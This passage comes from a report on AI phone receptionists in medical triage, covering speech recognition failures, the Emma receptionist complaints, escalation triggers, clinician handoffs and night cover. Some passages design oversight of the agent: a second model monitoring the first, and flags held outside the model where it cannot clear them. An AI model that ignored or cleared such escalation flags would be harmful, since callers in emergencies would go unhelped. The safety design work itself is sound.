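Requiring the rules and the model to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 32 emergencies. If the model can instead cancel any of the rules' flags it considers mistaken and keep all its own, the system catches exactly what the model would have caught alone. The rules then add nothing, although the design still appears to have two layers.

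The figure of 97 is optimistic because errors overlap in practice. For example, both detectors miss a mumbled symptom that never reaches the transcript. The overlap is probably greater between two language models. In Srirag's simulated conversations, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.73 at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.46 at best between a model and the correct level. Zhou and Li found that when two models agreed on "clinician review within 24 to 48 hours", they were right only about a quarter of the time. A second language model that monitors the first may therefore add less protection than a plain phrase list, even though it can interpret far more.

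If either detector can escalate a call, the phrase rule would fire on many harmless calls in which the caller says "no chest pain". It is safest to handle this inside the trigger, before it fires. When the wording is ambiguous, the system could ask one fixed question, such as "Do you have any pain, pressure or tightness in your chest now?", and escalate on anything except a clear "no". A clinician can approve and test that question along with the rest of the entry. The system should skip the question if the caller plainly reports chest pain, and once the trigger has fired, only a person should be able to cancel the escalation.

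## Callers whom an automated phone line fails to understand

If the speech software mishears a caller, that caller could report several symptoms on the trigger list without triggering an escalation. Some of the callers most likely to be misheard are also among the most seriously ill.

### What a nurse can hear and a transcript leaves out

A nurse on the phone can't see whether a caller is grey or sweating, or press on a painful belly, but she can hear a lot. She will probably notice if a man stops for breath every three words, even if he has rung about a prescription. Software that converts the call to text and checks only the text loses much of this information. The table shows what to expect based on how transcription works, though individual systems will vary.

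| Sign | Nurse on the phone | Software with only a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Pale, grey or sweaty skin | Has to ask | Has to ask |
| Struggling for breath | Hears gasps, short phrases and a weak voice | Gets the short phrases but not the gasps |
| Slurred speech | Hears it | Gets right or wrong words, with no mention of slurring |
| Confusion | Hears odd answers and hesitation | Gets the odd answers, if the words are right |
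| Crying or pain | Hears it | Gets nothing unless the caller mentions it |
| Silence | Hears it, and any sounds in the room | Gets a gap, if the system records its length |

Even a more accurate transcript doesn't show that a caller's speech is slurred. If the software transcribes every slurred word correctly, the text looks like a healthy caller's, and if it makes errors, they look like the result of a bad line. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to Basics* that speech-to-speech models preserve cues in the voice. A service would still have to test whether such a model detects new slurring and acts on it.

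### How often speech recognition fails

Tay's team tested seven widely used speech recognition systems on recordings of real people, some of them altered to imitate phone lines and other difficult conditions. The measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. These are the averages for English:

| Condition | Conversation | Reading aloud |
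|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| Landline or internet call (G.711) | 20.5% | 10.4% |
| Older mobile network (GSM) | 22.9% | 5.2% |
| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 87.6% | 6.7% |

In conversation, the systems got about one word in five wrong even without phone effects, and the phone line added few errors. An accuracy figure based on reading aloud is therefore a poor guide to real calls. The noise bursts, each less than half a second long, made the conversations almost unusable. For Japanese and Korean conversations, where the team counted characters instead of words, noise raised the average error rate to about 140%. A rate above 100% is possible only if the software adds text that nobody spoke. Invented text is more dangerous than garbled text because it can read normally and give the agent no reason to ask again.

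Results in one language don't carry over to another. On the older mobile network, the error rate in Korean conversation rose from 19.5% to 47.6%, while the rate in English rose by only three percentage points. An automated receptionist therefore needs a separate test in each language it offers.

Tay and colleagues also built test sets for children, older adults and people with accents, because training recordings come mostly from working-age adults who speak fairly standard varieties. Older voices tend to be quieter, breathier and slower, and second-language speakers may substitute sounds or stress different syllables. The English accent set contains only non-native accents, so it doesn't measure how well the systems recognise regional native accents such as Yorkshire.

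In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, a speech recognition model, on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands for Amazon's Alexa. After adjustment for age and other factors, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, although the gap was smaller with the larger version. The error rate was no higher for people with mild cognitive impairment than for the normal group. Loudness, voice quality and the proportion of pauses predicted errors.

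Cohn's study probably understates the problem on a real call, because the speakers read short set phrases and the team excluded people with severe impairment. The team also excluded the one command that contained a phone number, because it produced many errors for everyone. On a triage line, a wrong callback number could make it impossible to reach a caller who gets cut off.

Neither study focused on medical terms. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patient watchdog, explains that AI receptionists sometimes ask callers to spell words, even in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet, because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But most people can't spell their own medication, and the callers most likely to be asked have strong local accents or names that are uncommon in English.

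### Why the sickest callers can be the hardest to transcribe

A stroke can slur speech or leave someone unable to find words, and someone in a severe asthma attack may manage only one word at a time. Speech recognition has difficulty with single words. Tay and colleagues say that very short utterances lead to wrong or invented text in most cases. Their test set for such utterances used phrases of fewer than six words.

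An agent such as CareConnect, which ends a turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, could also cut off a caller who pauses longer than that for breath. Tay and colleagues warn that speech software may then fill in a likely ending. If a woman calling about an appointment says "I can't", stops for air, and then says "breathe", the software could plausibly turn the first part into "I can't come", and the agent would offer her another day.

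Neither Tay's team nor Cohn's recorded people during a stroke or an asthma attack, so their studies don't show how much worse speech recognition gets in an emergency. It is fairly clear that it does get worse, though, because these conditions produce the quiet, broken speech that the software handles badly.

### Emma in South Yorkshire

Judith Butterfield, 71, was recovering from a stroke that had left her speech fragmented and affected the right side of her body. According to Digital Trends, she told the BBC that Emma, the AI receptionist at her GP surgery in South Yorkshire, repeatedly failed to understand her when she tried to book an appointment. It could not make out her name, and it asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the phone with only one hand. She eventually registered with another practice, and her former surgery has since withdrawn the system.

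The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports Healthwatch Rotherham's finding that the AI receptionist Emma "does not respond well to variations in speech", including regional accents and speech impediments. One patient told the watchdog they had hung up and given up on booking. Healthwatch Doncaster heard from a woman whose answers were not understood in four separate calls.

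Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) quotes a reply from QuantumLoopAI, which makes Emma. The company says that it trained the system on a wide range of accents and dialects, that Emma makes no clinical decisions, that calls it can't understand go to reception, and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. It also says that more than 90% of callers notice a better service. The statement gives no error rates for any accent or speech impairment.

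The company's description and the patients' accounts may both be accurate, because suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery decides how many times a caller must ask for a person before being put through. But callers like Butterfield, whose name the system couldn't recognise, have to make that request through the same speech recognition.

These accounts document failures of access, and none reports that a patient died, was injured or was diagnosed late because of Emma. The closest account concerns a woman in serious pain who needed to be seen that day. Healthwatch Doncaster says the system kept repeating itself and could not understand her, and she ended up in tears. After she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to A&E, and she hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster doesn't say what was wrong with her or whether she went, so the advice could have been correct. But "go to A&E" is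 a disposition, which seems to conflict with the claim that Emma makes no clinical decisions, unless it was a fixed safety message.

Surgeries would not see from their figures that an automated line had failed to understand a caller, because the reports they receive count the call as answered. The Digital Marketplace listing for Emma promises "zero missed patient contact", but a line can answer every call without understanding every caller.

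The complaints can't show how common such failures are, since people mostly contact Healthwatch when something has gone wrong. Healthwatch Doncaster also heard from many people, especially younger patients, who prefer the new system. A surgery in Barnsley, where the automated line had struggled with the local accent, would make the same choice again. Phone lines answered by people exclude some callers too. In Stamma's *Patient experiences*, a person who stammers describes GP staff rushing them and laughing at them on the phone. Other callers hang up while waiting in a queue. These accounts don't include counts of the callers each arrangement loses, so they can't show which loses more.

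### Callers who speak for someone else or hold back

Joan Downing, a 70-year-old patient in Doncaster, rang Emma because her brother's legs were badly swollen. The GP sent a paramedic in less than an hour, and the cause was a side effect of his medication, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de pacienți ai medicilor de familie din UK*. A relative who speaks clearly can get help for someone who would struggle to use the system. But Healthwatch Doncaster warns that relatives may get details slightly wrong or not know the patient's history. Relatives also speak in place of the patient. If a son describes his father as "a bit out of breath", a nurse can ask to hear the father speak, and an automated system should pass the call to someone who can.

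An agent needs to establish early who is ill and whether the caller is with them. This matters most with babies. If a mother says "he's burning up" and the agent records her date of birth instead of her son's, the fever looks like an adult's, for which the time limit for reaching a nurse is much longer. A baby also can't describe symptoms, and a weak or unusual cry may not appear in the transcript.

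Some callers play their symptoms down. A man who reports a tight chest may call it "just a bit of indigestion", and a language model may triage the call accordingly. A nurse who heard him catching his breath would have a reason to doubt his explanation. A binding rule would escalate the call anyway because he reported chest tightness.

People who cannot talk freely are harder to detect. A woman whose violent partner is in the room can't safely answer "Why are you calling today?", and a man calling from work may not want to mention suicidal thoughts. The agent could ask "Can you talk freely?" and then use questions that need only a yes or no. It should also transfer anyone who asks for a person without requiring a reason, because the caller may not be able to say it aloud.

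### Treating failure to understand as a trigger

When the system can't understand a caller, it has no answers to the questions about threats to life. It hasn't triaged the caller, so it has no basis for booking an appointment, taking a message or ending the call. This argument for escalation holds whether or not misunderstood callers are sicker than others.

If emergencies make callers' speech harder to transcribe, the argument for transferring callers the system fails to understand is stronger. Suppose 20 of 1,000 callers have an emergency, and the system twice fails to understand 20% of them but only 5% of the other 980. It would then transfer 53 callers for this reason. Four of them, or about one in 13, would have an emergency, compared with one in 50 among all callers. These percentages are invented, but a service could measure its own.

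A draft entry for the trigger list could fire on any of these findings:

- The system has failed twice to understand the caller.
- The line is open, but nobody answers a repeated question.
- The caller is crying, gasping or too distressed to explain.
- The caller asks for a person or says that they can't talk.

The agent would immediately transfer the caller to a clinician, without asking further questions. QuantumLoopAI says that such calls go to reception, which is better than nothing, but Mellor's study showed that receptionists can miss strokes too. The third finding also requires software that analyses sound, because crying and gasping rarely appear in text. That software would need testing on real callers.

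As a partial safeguard, surgeries can already keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this list is one of their most valuable tools, but almost no patients know about it, and some surgeries accept requests to join only by email or online form. The list would suit Butterfield, whose difficulty is long-standing, but it can't protect someone whose speech has only just become slurred, or a listed patient whose daughter calls from her own phone.

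The main objection is that easy transfers bring back the queues that the software was meant to remove. Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI Emma, you're fired* describes how frustrated patients at the Gordon House practice learned to force Emma to put them through to a receptionist. The queues built up again, and the practice gave up on the system. But if a service has too few staff to take these transfers, allowing many failed attempts before a transfer only hides the shortage.

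There is little to guide how many failed attempts to allow before a caller gets a person. Healthwatch Doncaster reports that some clinicians think asking once for a person should be enough, but it cites no study comparing different limits, and a caller asking for a person is different from the agent failing to understand an answer. The draft's limit of two is therefore a judgement. In an invented example, the agent asks five questions, and each attempt to understand an answer fails 10% of the time for most callers but 60% of the time for someone with impaired speech. The caller gets a person once the number of consecutive failures on one question reaches the limit.

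| Failures allowed before transfer | Most callers transferred | Callers with impaired speech transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 5% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 70% |

A limit of one failed attempt before transfer would overwhelm most practices. Raising the limit from two to three spares about one in 22 ordinary callers a transfer, but keeps another fifth of callers with impaired speech on the automated line. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a caller whom the software has misunderstood once is probably more likely to be misunderstood again.

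The system should count its failures to understand a caller across the whole call and across recent calls from the same number. If the count restarts with each question, the system can fail to understand a caller once on every question and never reach the limit. If it restarts with each call, it doesn't help callers who ring repeatedly, such as the woman who rang four times.

An automated phone agent can count only the misunderstandings it detects. If the software transcribes "I can't breathe" as "I can't come", the agent records no failure. It would catch some of these errors if it read the caller's reason back before acting on it and counted anything other than a clear "yes" as another failed attempt.

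## Making the handoff to a clinician happen

Detecting a red flag protects the caller only if the caller then reaches someone who can act on it. Before that happens, a service can lose the caller in a queue, in a failed transfer or during the wait for a callback that never comes.

### From the trigger to the nurse's first words

For the man whose chest has felt tight since breakfast, the handoff could go like this:

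1. The agent stops booking at once, even if it is halfway through offering him Friday at ten.
2. It tells him plainly what is happening: "Chest tightness can be serious, so I'm putting you through to a nurse now. Please stay on the line."
3. The system dials the nurse. While the phone rings, the agent confirms where he is and which number to ring if the line drops.
4. When the nurse answers, the agent briefs her: "Man of 61, at home, chest tight since breakfast. I haven't asked about other symptoms."
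5. The agent stays on the line until she is talking to him. If nobody picks up within the time limit, the system moves to the next route on its list.
6. The system records the time of each step.

A question is worth delaying the handoff only if the answer changes where the call should go or helps someone find the caller. The address is worth asking for because the caller may not be at the one on record, and an ambulance operator who takes a call placed by software may see the practice's number instead of the caller's. It is also worth asking whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. Date of birth, medications and appointment details can wait.

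A briefing can be quick. In Copenhagen, emergency calls reach the police first and begin with a conference between the police and a medical dispatcher. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this conference took about 15 seconds on average.

The briefing should include the finding that triggered the escalation. It takes only a few seconds to say "sudden weakness on one side, began at ten past nine". *Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay* covers 3,546 Danish stroke patients whose emergency call came within three hours of the first symptoms. Dispatchers recognised 75% of the strokes, and the delay before hospital was about 33 minutes shorter for those patients than for the rest, after adjustment for age, severity and other factors. The recognised strokes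 may have been easier to handle in ways the adjustment missed, so a good briefing might save less time than that.

If the patient has collapsed, the caller may need instructions before anyone answers. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that general-purpose AI models did well on the basic steps of resuscitation but missed important elements. A purpose-built agent gave every instruction on the checklists, though the emergencies were simulated. A booking agent should therefore read out only fixed instructions that clinicians have approved.

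The recorded times are useful only if the service defines them well. Under NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026), a call to NHS 111 counts as answered only when a person picks up. Callers who need a clinician "immediately" should get one within 20 minutes. For a callback, the clock stops when the clinician first tries the number, so an unanswered call at 19 minutes meets the standard. For a warm transfer, it stops when the clinical triage begins, which is the better rule for any red flag.

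### Five ways to pass on a call

The system can tell callers to dial the emergency number, connect them to it, transfer them to a nurse, put them in a queue, or arrange a callback.

Telling callers to dial for help leaves the next step to them. The closest equivalent that has been measured is advice to go to an emergency department. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) tracked whether NHS 111 callers in London followed that advice, and *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* did the same for adults in Yorkshire and the Humber. Both studies also tracked callers for whom NHS 111 arranged an ambulance.

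| | Told to go to an emergency department | Ambulance arranged |
|---|---|---|
| London: that service was the next one recorded | 42% | 69% |
| London: no further service recorded | 34% | 10% |
| Yorkshire: reached an emergency department within 48 hours | 69% | 70% |
| Yorkshire: median time from call to arrival | 57 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Yorkshire: admitted, among those who arrived | 16% | 51% |

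The London figure of 42% is lower partly because it counts only the next service the patient used. Another 22% went to an out-of-hours GP, a walk-in centre or a similar unit first. Some of the 34% with no further record probably went somewhere the linked records didn't cover, since one in ten patients with an ambulance on the way also has no further record. Even so, about three in ten of the Yorkshire callers didn't reach an emergency department within two days of being told to go. Dialling 999 takes less effort than travelling to a hospital, so more callers might do it, but neither study measured that.

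Connecting the call removes that step and brings a trained crew to people who are much more likely to need admission, although the Yorkshire times show that it doesn't necessarily get them to hospital sooner. The 30% who never arrived did not all refuse, because ambulance crews treat some patients at home and take others directly to a ward.

A warm transfer to a nurse avoids both the second call and the unexplained wait if someone briefs the nurse. NHS England counts any call that staff transfer while the caller is on hold as a warm transfer, without requiring a briefing, so many patients could still have to repeat their story even where the rate of warm transfers is high.

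Some callers hang up while waiting in a queue. According to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026), callers to NHS 111 waited 81 seconds on average that month and 4.6% gave up, compared with 64 seconds and 3.4% in May. The longer wait probably explains the increase, though two months of data can't establish that. The figures exclude callers who hang up during the recorded menu. If a nurse's queue lost 4.6% of the 20 emergencies in the earlier example of a 1,000-call night, it would lose nearly one emergency a night, about as many as the stricter trigger setting misses.

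A patient may still need care after the caller hangs up. In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) analysed 972,221 calls about children, 11% of which ended before the caller received a recommendation. By their published counts, 29% of the children in those unfinished calls went to an emergency department within 48 hours, compared with 20% of all the children.

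Callbacks can also fail to happen. Lewis and colleagues excluded 2,303 calls that had ended with a plan to speak to a clinician but had no record of the conversation. That is about one for every 110 calls that did reach a clinician, though some of the missing conversations may have happened without being documented.

A system should connect the call itself when the trigger requires an ambulance, and make a warm transfer when it requires a nurse. A queue is acceptable only if flagged callers go to the front and an alarm sounds when the time limit is close. A callback is a fallback for when the line drops or the caller can't stay on the phone, and the alert should stay open until the clinician has spoken to the patient.

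### What makes a rule binding

An escalation rule that exists only in a language model's instructions is fragile, so the software has to record the triggered red flag outside the model, where the model can't clear it. The software should also take away the model's booking tools and its ability to end the call. The model can still reassure the caller while the clinician's phone rings.

If the detector crashes, the transcript doesn't arrive or the software can't determine whether a trigger has fired, the system should transfer the call as though one had. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software had so much downtime during its trial that it processed only 75% of emergency calls. Dispatchers there still heard every call, so the outages removed only an extra check. On an automated line, a detector that catches 95% of emergencies but runs 75% of the time would catch about 71% of them, so the agent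 shouldn't take calls while the detector is down.

An organisation can defeat mandatory escalation without changing the software, for example if a practice manager tells staff on a busy Monday to book the "chest pain ones" as routine. A written policy should allow only a named clinical role, such as the duty nurse or duty GP, to lower the urgency of a flagged call, and only after speaking to the caller. Receptionists may still raise it. The clinician should record the new disposition and a reason that a later reviewer can check, such as "sore for three days after lifting, worse when he presses on it, not breathless or sweating" rather than "sounded fine".

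### Lowering the urgency on purpose

Clinicians review many of NHS 111's urgent dispositions and often lower their urgency. Ambulance services in England rank calls from category 1, for immediate threats to life, to category 4. When a 111 assessment ends in a category 3 or 4 ambulance or an emergency department, a clinician may speak to the caller before the disposition becomes final. NHS England collects data on the number of these reviews, the waiting times, and how many callers have their urgency raised or lowered. Since April 2026 it has also collected data on where callers went after their urgency was lowered, including how many received only self-care advice.

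Call handlers flag so many calls that some review is hard to avoid. Lewis and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians downgraded 74% of the calls passed to them, and another in which GPs downgraded 73% of the emergency department advice they reviewed. Those rates could mean that the handlers were too cautious or that the reviewers weren't cautious enough, and only the patients' outcomes can show which.

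The outcomes for children are fairly reassuring. Clinicians recommended care at home in 31% of their calls and non-clinicians in 0.9%. Among children who went to an emergency department despite that advice, those advised by a clinician were not clearly more likely to be admitted, although their odds could have been up to 80% higher. These calls date from 2014 to 2017. In Sexton's more recent data, clinicians underestimated the sickest patients more often than the handlers had.

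Reviewing category 2 calls is riskier, because the category includes most suspected heart attacks and strokes. Patient Safety Learning carries a Health Service Journal report on a pilot of such reviews for 999 calls. NHS England told the journal that the reviews had cut ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents, but the report doesn't include how anyone checked for incidents. At three ambulance trusts, clinicians reviewed about 40% of category 2 calls, and an ambulance still left as soon as one was free. The West Midlands trust instead held some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes for the review.

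The arrangement at the first three trusts is the better model for an automated system because the review doesn't delay the patient's care if the original decision was right. The software would request the ambulance or the nurse at once and keep the request open until a clinician who has spoken to the caller cancels it. The software must still follow the rule, but a trained clinician can correct its decision.

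### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A randomized trial in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019 tested how emergency dispatchers respond to automated warnings. Software analyzed the audio of emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate crossed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw a conspicuous on-screen alert or nothing. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

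The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest and gave resuscitation instructions about equally often.

Across all the calls it processed, the software found 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It also raised many more false alarms. Only 18% of its flags were real arrests, compared with 56% of the dispatchers' flags.

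The trial left too little room for improvement to show that alerts don't work. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls. Perfect use of the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

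Blomberg's team also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised total emergency dispatches by 2.7%.

Research on such alerts has grown slowly since then. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review, found only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* describes software that recognised 63.0% of strokes, while call-takers recognised 52.7%. That comparison doesn't show how call-takers would respond to the software's alerts.

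A later Swedish trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), did have staff use software's advice. It covered 1,245 occasions when at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. In about half, the dispatcher saw which patient the software rated as most at risk. The first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, as crews later recorded them, 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it. Sending ambulances at random would have achieved this 55.7% of the time.

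The Swedish result is fragile because the team stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 cases and the difference was only just statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues say that rerunning the step that fills in missing data could change whether it is significant. The trial's task, choosing between patients already assessed as low priority, also differs from finding an emergency in a call about an appointment.

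The study's most useful finding for override rules is that dispatchers did more harm than good, on average, when they rejected the software's advice. They followed it 80.9% of the time, and always following it would have raised the success rate to an estimated 72.2%. Choices that the screen marked as high-confidence were right more often than the rest (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed both kinds about equally often.

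Neither trial tested a binding rule. Both suggest that some of a warning's benefit is lost when people are free to disregard it, but the estimates for full compliance were calculated afterwards. The trials also don't justify making every alert binding. A rule that sent an ambulance for each of the Copenhagen alerts would be wrong about four times in five. A rule that made the dispatcher ask again whether the patient was awake and breathing normally would take only seconds, but nobody tested that either.

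The better argument for binding rules on an automated line is that no dispatcher is listening. In Copenhagen, a trained person had heard the whole call and could recognise the cardiac arrest without the alert. If an automated booking agent ignores a warning about a tight chest, no person will know that the caller mentioned it. A binding transfer to a nurse puts a trained person back on the call, and the added burden is modest even when most of the flags are false.

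### When the caller refuses

A mandatory escalation rule binds the software, not the caller. A caller who reports a red-flag symptom may say, "I don't want a nurse, just move my Thursday appointment." He can hang up, but his refusal doesn't clear the red flag or allow the software to resume booking.

The agent can make it easier for him to stay on the line. If the practice's nurses can change appointments, it can say, "The nurse can move Thursday for you as well," while the phone rings. It should explain the reason for the transfer once more and then stop, because a long argument gives him more time to hang up. If he hangs up, the alert stays open and a clinician calls him within the original five minutes.

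Only a clinician should accept the caller's refusal. He may have good reasons, such as a diagnosis from last week that explains the tightness, or he may not have understood the risk. Low oxygen, a stroke or alcohol can also leave someone unable to make the decision, and software that processes only words is poorly equipped to detect this. The clinician can ask who is with him, tell him which changes should make him dial 999, and record that he declined.

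Callers also refuse on behalf of other people. A daughter may say that her father's face has dropped but that he doesn't want any fuss. He may be confused by the stroke itself, so the agent should still connect the ambulance service, whose staff can ask to speak to him.

### When the caller is suicidal

Automatically sending an ambulance to a suicidal caller can itself cause harm. Someone who rang about a prescription, and who has thoughts of suicide but no immediate plan, may find a crew at the door, in some places with police. That can frighten the caller and reveal their state to a family member or a violent partner. It also gives them a reason never to mention suicide to the practice again.

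Crisis line staff are used to long conversations about suicide and can often help a caller through the worst hour without sending anyone, but transferring to a crisis line isn't enough for every caller. The staff can't treat an overdose and may not know where the caller is, and the caller may have to wait. Crisis lines also differ in whether they send emergency help without the caller's consent, so a service should check its local line's policy before adding the line to its trigger list. Reading out the number is less reliable than transferring the call, because the caller has to dial again and automated crisis messages can fail to appear.

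The London and Yorkshire studies group callers by the advice they received, not by whether they were suicidal, so their figures can't show how many suicidal callers would complete either handoff.

The draft trigger for suicidal thoughts calls for an ambulance only if the caller has acted on them or is about to. The agent could ask, "Have you taken anything or hurt yourself today?" A yes should count as having acted even if the caller feels well, because someone who has taken too much paracetamol can feel well for the first day while liver damage develops. For other callers, the clinician who takes the transfer can bring in the crisis line and stay on until its staff have taken over.

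The agent should take care when asking for the address, since a suicidal caller may take the question as a sign that the police are coming. It can explain that it needs the address in case the line drops, as long as it also says truthfully who might use the address. It should never promise that nobody will come.

If the caller hangs up after saying "I've taken the tablets", the system should immediately pass their address and phone number to the ambulance service. If the caller described only suicidal thoughts, a clinician should ring back immediately. If nobody answers, the clinician has to decide whether to send someone to the address, based on what the caller said, including any method they mentioned, and their medical record.

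## Covering nights and weekends

Most of the week is after hours: Denmark's out-of-hours service covers 128 of the week's 168 hours, from 4 pm to 8 am on weekdays and all weekend. Fewer clinicians are on duty then, and the usual dispositions are harder to carry out. At 9 pm there are no same-day appointments, so someone who would have seen a GP at noon must go to a treatment centre or hospital, or wait. A routine insulin refill becomes urgent if the caller is about to run out and the pharmacy is closed. The caller's usual doctor is off duty, and whoever answers often can't open the patient's record.

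### Who answers in five countries

NHS 111 is England's single phone number for urgent care, day and night. It received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, and clinicians or clinical advisers assessed 45% of triaged calls, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). About a fifth of final dispositions came with an appointment. A recorded menu directs callers before a person answers, and 111 online handles some patients without a call.

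The Netherlands has 101 out-of-hours posts, where triagists work under a GP's supervision. In *Zorg via de huisartsenspoedpost*, Rijpkema, Hek and colleagues (2026) report that 3% of contacts in 2025 were life-threatening (U1) and 14% were urgent (U2). Triagists usually pass U0 and U1 cases straight to ambulance control. The posts have trouble filling shifts, and one response is to accept only urgent problems at night.

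More than 91% of Dutch posts also offer a digital questionnaire before triage, and 8% to 10% of patients use it. These figures come from *Digitale triage- en consultvoorbereiding in de huisartsenzorg; Huisartsenspoedpost* (2025), a draft report by Digizo.nu, a Dutch body that evaluates digital care. The questionnaire directs people with urgent problems to dial 112 or phone the post. A triagist reads the other patients' answers and decides what to do. At the lowest urgency, however, most of the questionnaire products give automatic advice with no clinician involved.

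In Germany, medically trained staff answer 116117 around the clock, and some regions add staff for public holidays, according to heise online's *Telephone & digital*. Patients can also assess themselves online. Sturm (2026), in *Dialog-Automation für eine effiziente und qualitätsgesicherte Patientensteuerung*, describes a plan by the doctors' association for the North Rhine region to launch a conversational AI on the region's 116117 line at the end of 2026. The system would complete 15% to 20% of cases itself, with a target of misrouting fewer than 2% of calls. The association's existing agent, which serves its member doctors, recognises 75% to 80% of requests. The tasks differ, but meeting the target would probably require a large improvement.

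Australia's 1800MEDICARE connects callers to registered nurses at any hour and took a million calls in its first ten months (Yesil, 2026, *Over 170,000 Emergency Visits Diverted by Triage Service*). Nearly 60,000 callers had a free virtual consultation with a GP, which partly makes up for GP practices being closed at night and on weekends. The title's figure of 170,000 diverted visits is based on where callers were sent, so it doesn't show that they were safe at home.

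The United States has no national equivalent, so each practice arranges its own cover. Some pay a nurse line. Others use an answering service whose operator takes a message and pages the doctor on call, and some have only a recording that tells callers to dial 911 in an emergency. Practices therefore adopt voice agents individually, and the same product may transfer callers to a nurse at one practice and to a voicemail box at another.

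### A model protocol

This draft is for an imaginary English practice. At night, its voice agent can turn to a nurse line (shared with neighbouring practices), an on-call doctor and a partner service in another region. The five-minute limit comes from the trigger list. The other times are judgements that the practice's clinicians would have to approve.

| | Ambulance now | Clinician within 5 minutes | Clinician tonight | Morning |
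|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sudden one-sided weakness | Chest tightness | Insulin that will run out before morning | Moving Thursday's appointment |
| First contact | Ambulance service, by direct connection | Nurse line, ahead of unflagged calls | Nurse, by callback within an hour | Practice's morning list |
| How long the system waits | 30 seconds, then redials on a second line | 2 minutes | 45 minutes | Until 8.30 am |
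| Who comes next | Doctor on call, while redialling continues | Doctor on call at 2 minutes, partner service at 3, ambulance service at 5 | Doctor on call at 45 minutes, partner service at 60 | Duty doctor |
| What the caller hears | "I'm connecting you to the ambulance service. If we're cut off, dial 999." | "I'm ringing a nurse. If nobody answers within five minutes, I'll connect you to the ambulance service." | "A nurse will ring by 11.40. If she hasn't, ring back and you'll go to the front." | "The practice will ring after 8.30. Nobody will see this message before then." |

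For calls in the second column, the caller keeps his place in the nurse's queue while the system rings the others, and the first clinician to answer takes the call. The agent updates him every minute and keeps listening. If he starts gasping, the system switches to the steps in the first column. If a caller has suicidal thoughts but has not acted on them and isn't about to, the system turns to the crisis line at five minutes instead of the ambulance service, and keeps trying to reach a clinician.

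Every caller in the last two columns also hears which changes should make them dial 999. A clinician needs to read the morning list, because a record can arrive without anyone acting on it. Mark Simpson told NHS 111 that he had had chest pain for about seven hours. His GP practice received a record of the call, but nobody passed it to a clinician, according to the coroner's report, *Mark Simpson* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary).

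### When part of the chain fails

An on-call phone can ring in an empty room or go to voicemail, and software may mistake the voicemail greeting for an answer. The clinician should have to press a key to accept the call, and the system should treat anything else as no answer. A test call at the start of each shift would catch a flat battery or an out-of-date rota. Emergency lines fail even in daytime. In 2010, the Dutch health inspectorate, Inspectie voor de Gezondheidszorg, made an emergency call to each of the country's nearly 4,400 GP practices, and about one in four fell short of the inspectorate's standard, which included answering within 30 seconds.

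If a flagged call drops, the system should ring back at once while it keeps looking for a clinician. If the caller rings back first, the system should recognise the number and resume the escalation instead of starting with a greeting. If the trigger called for an ambulance, the system should pass the address and number to the ambulance service without waiting for the caller to pick up.

If nobody has called back by the deadline, the next step should start automatically, so that the patient's safety doesn't depend on a busy nurse noticing the time. If the caller doesn't answer the callback, the clinician tries again within five minutes, then tries any other number on file, and then decides whether to send someone to the address.

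An outage can disable the agent and its safeguards together. The telephone company, rather than the practice's own server, should therefore divert calls to the nurse line when the agent stops responding. A separate monitor can place a test call every few minutes and alert a person if the call fails. If the phone lines themselves fail, the company can play a fixed message that gives callers the numbers 111 and 999.

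A fault at the supplier could affect hundreds of practices at once and send all their callers to the same few nurses. England used to have a national service that took some NHS 111 calls when a local provider was overloaded, but it closed in February 2025, as NHS England notes in its monthly figures. A practice should ask who else shares its backup.

### Two, three or four nurses

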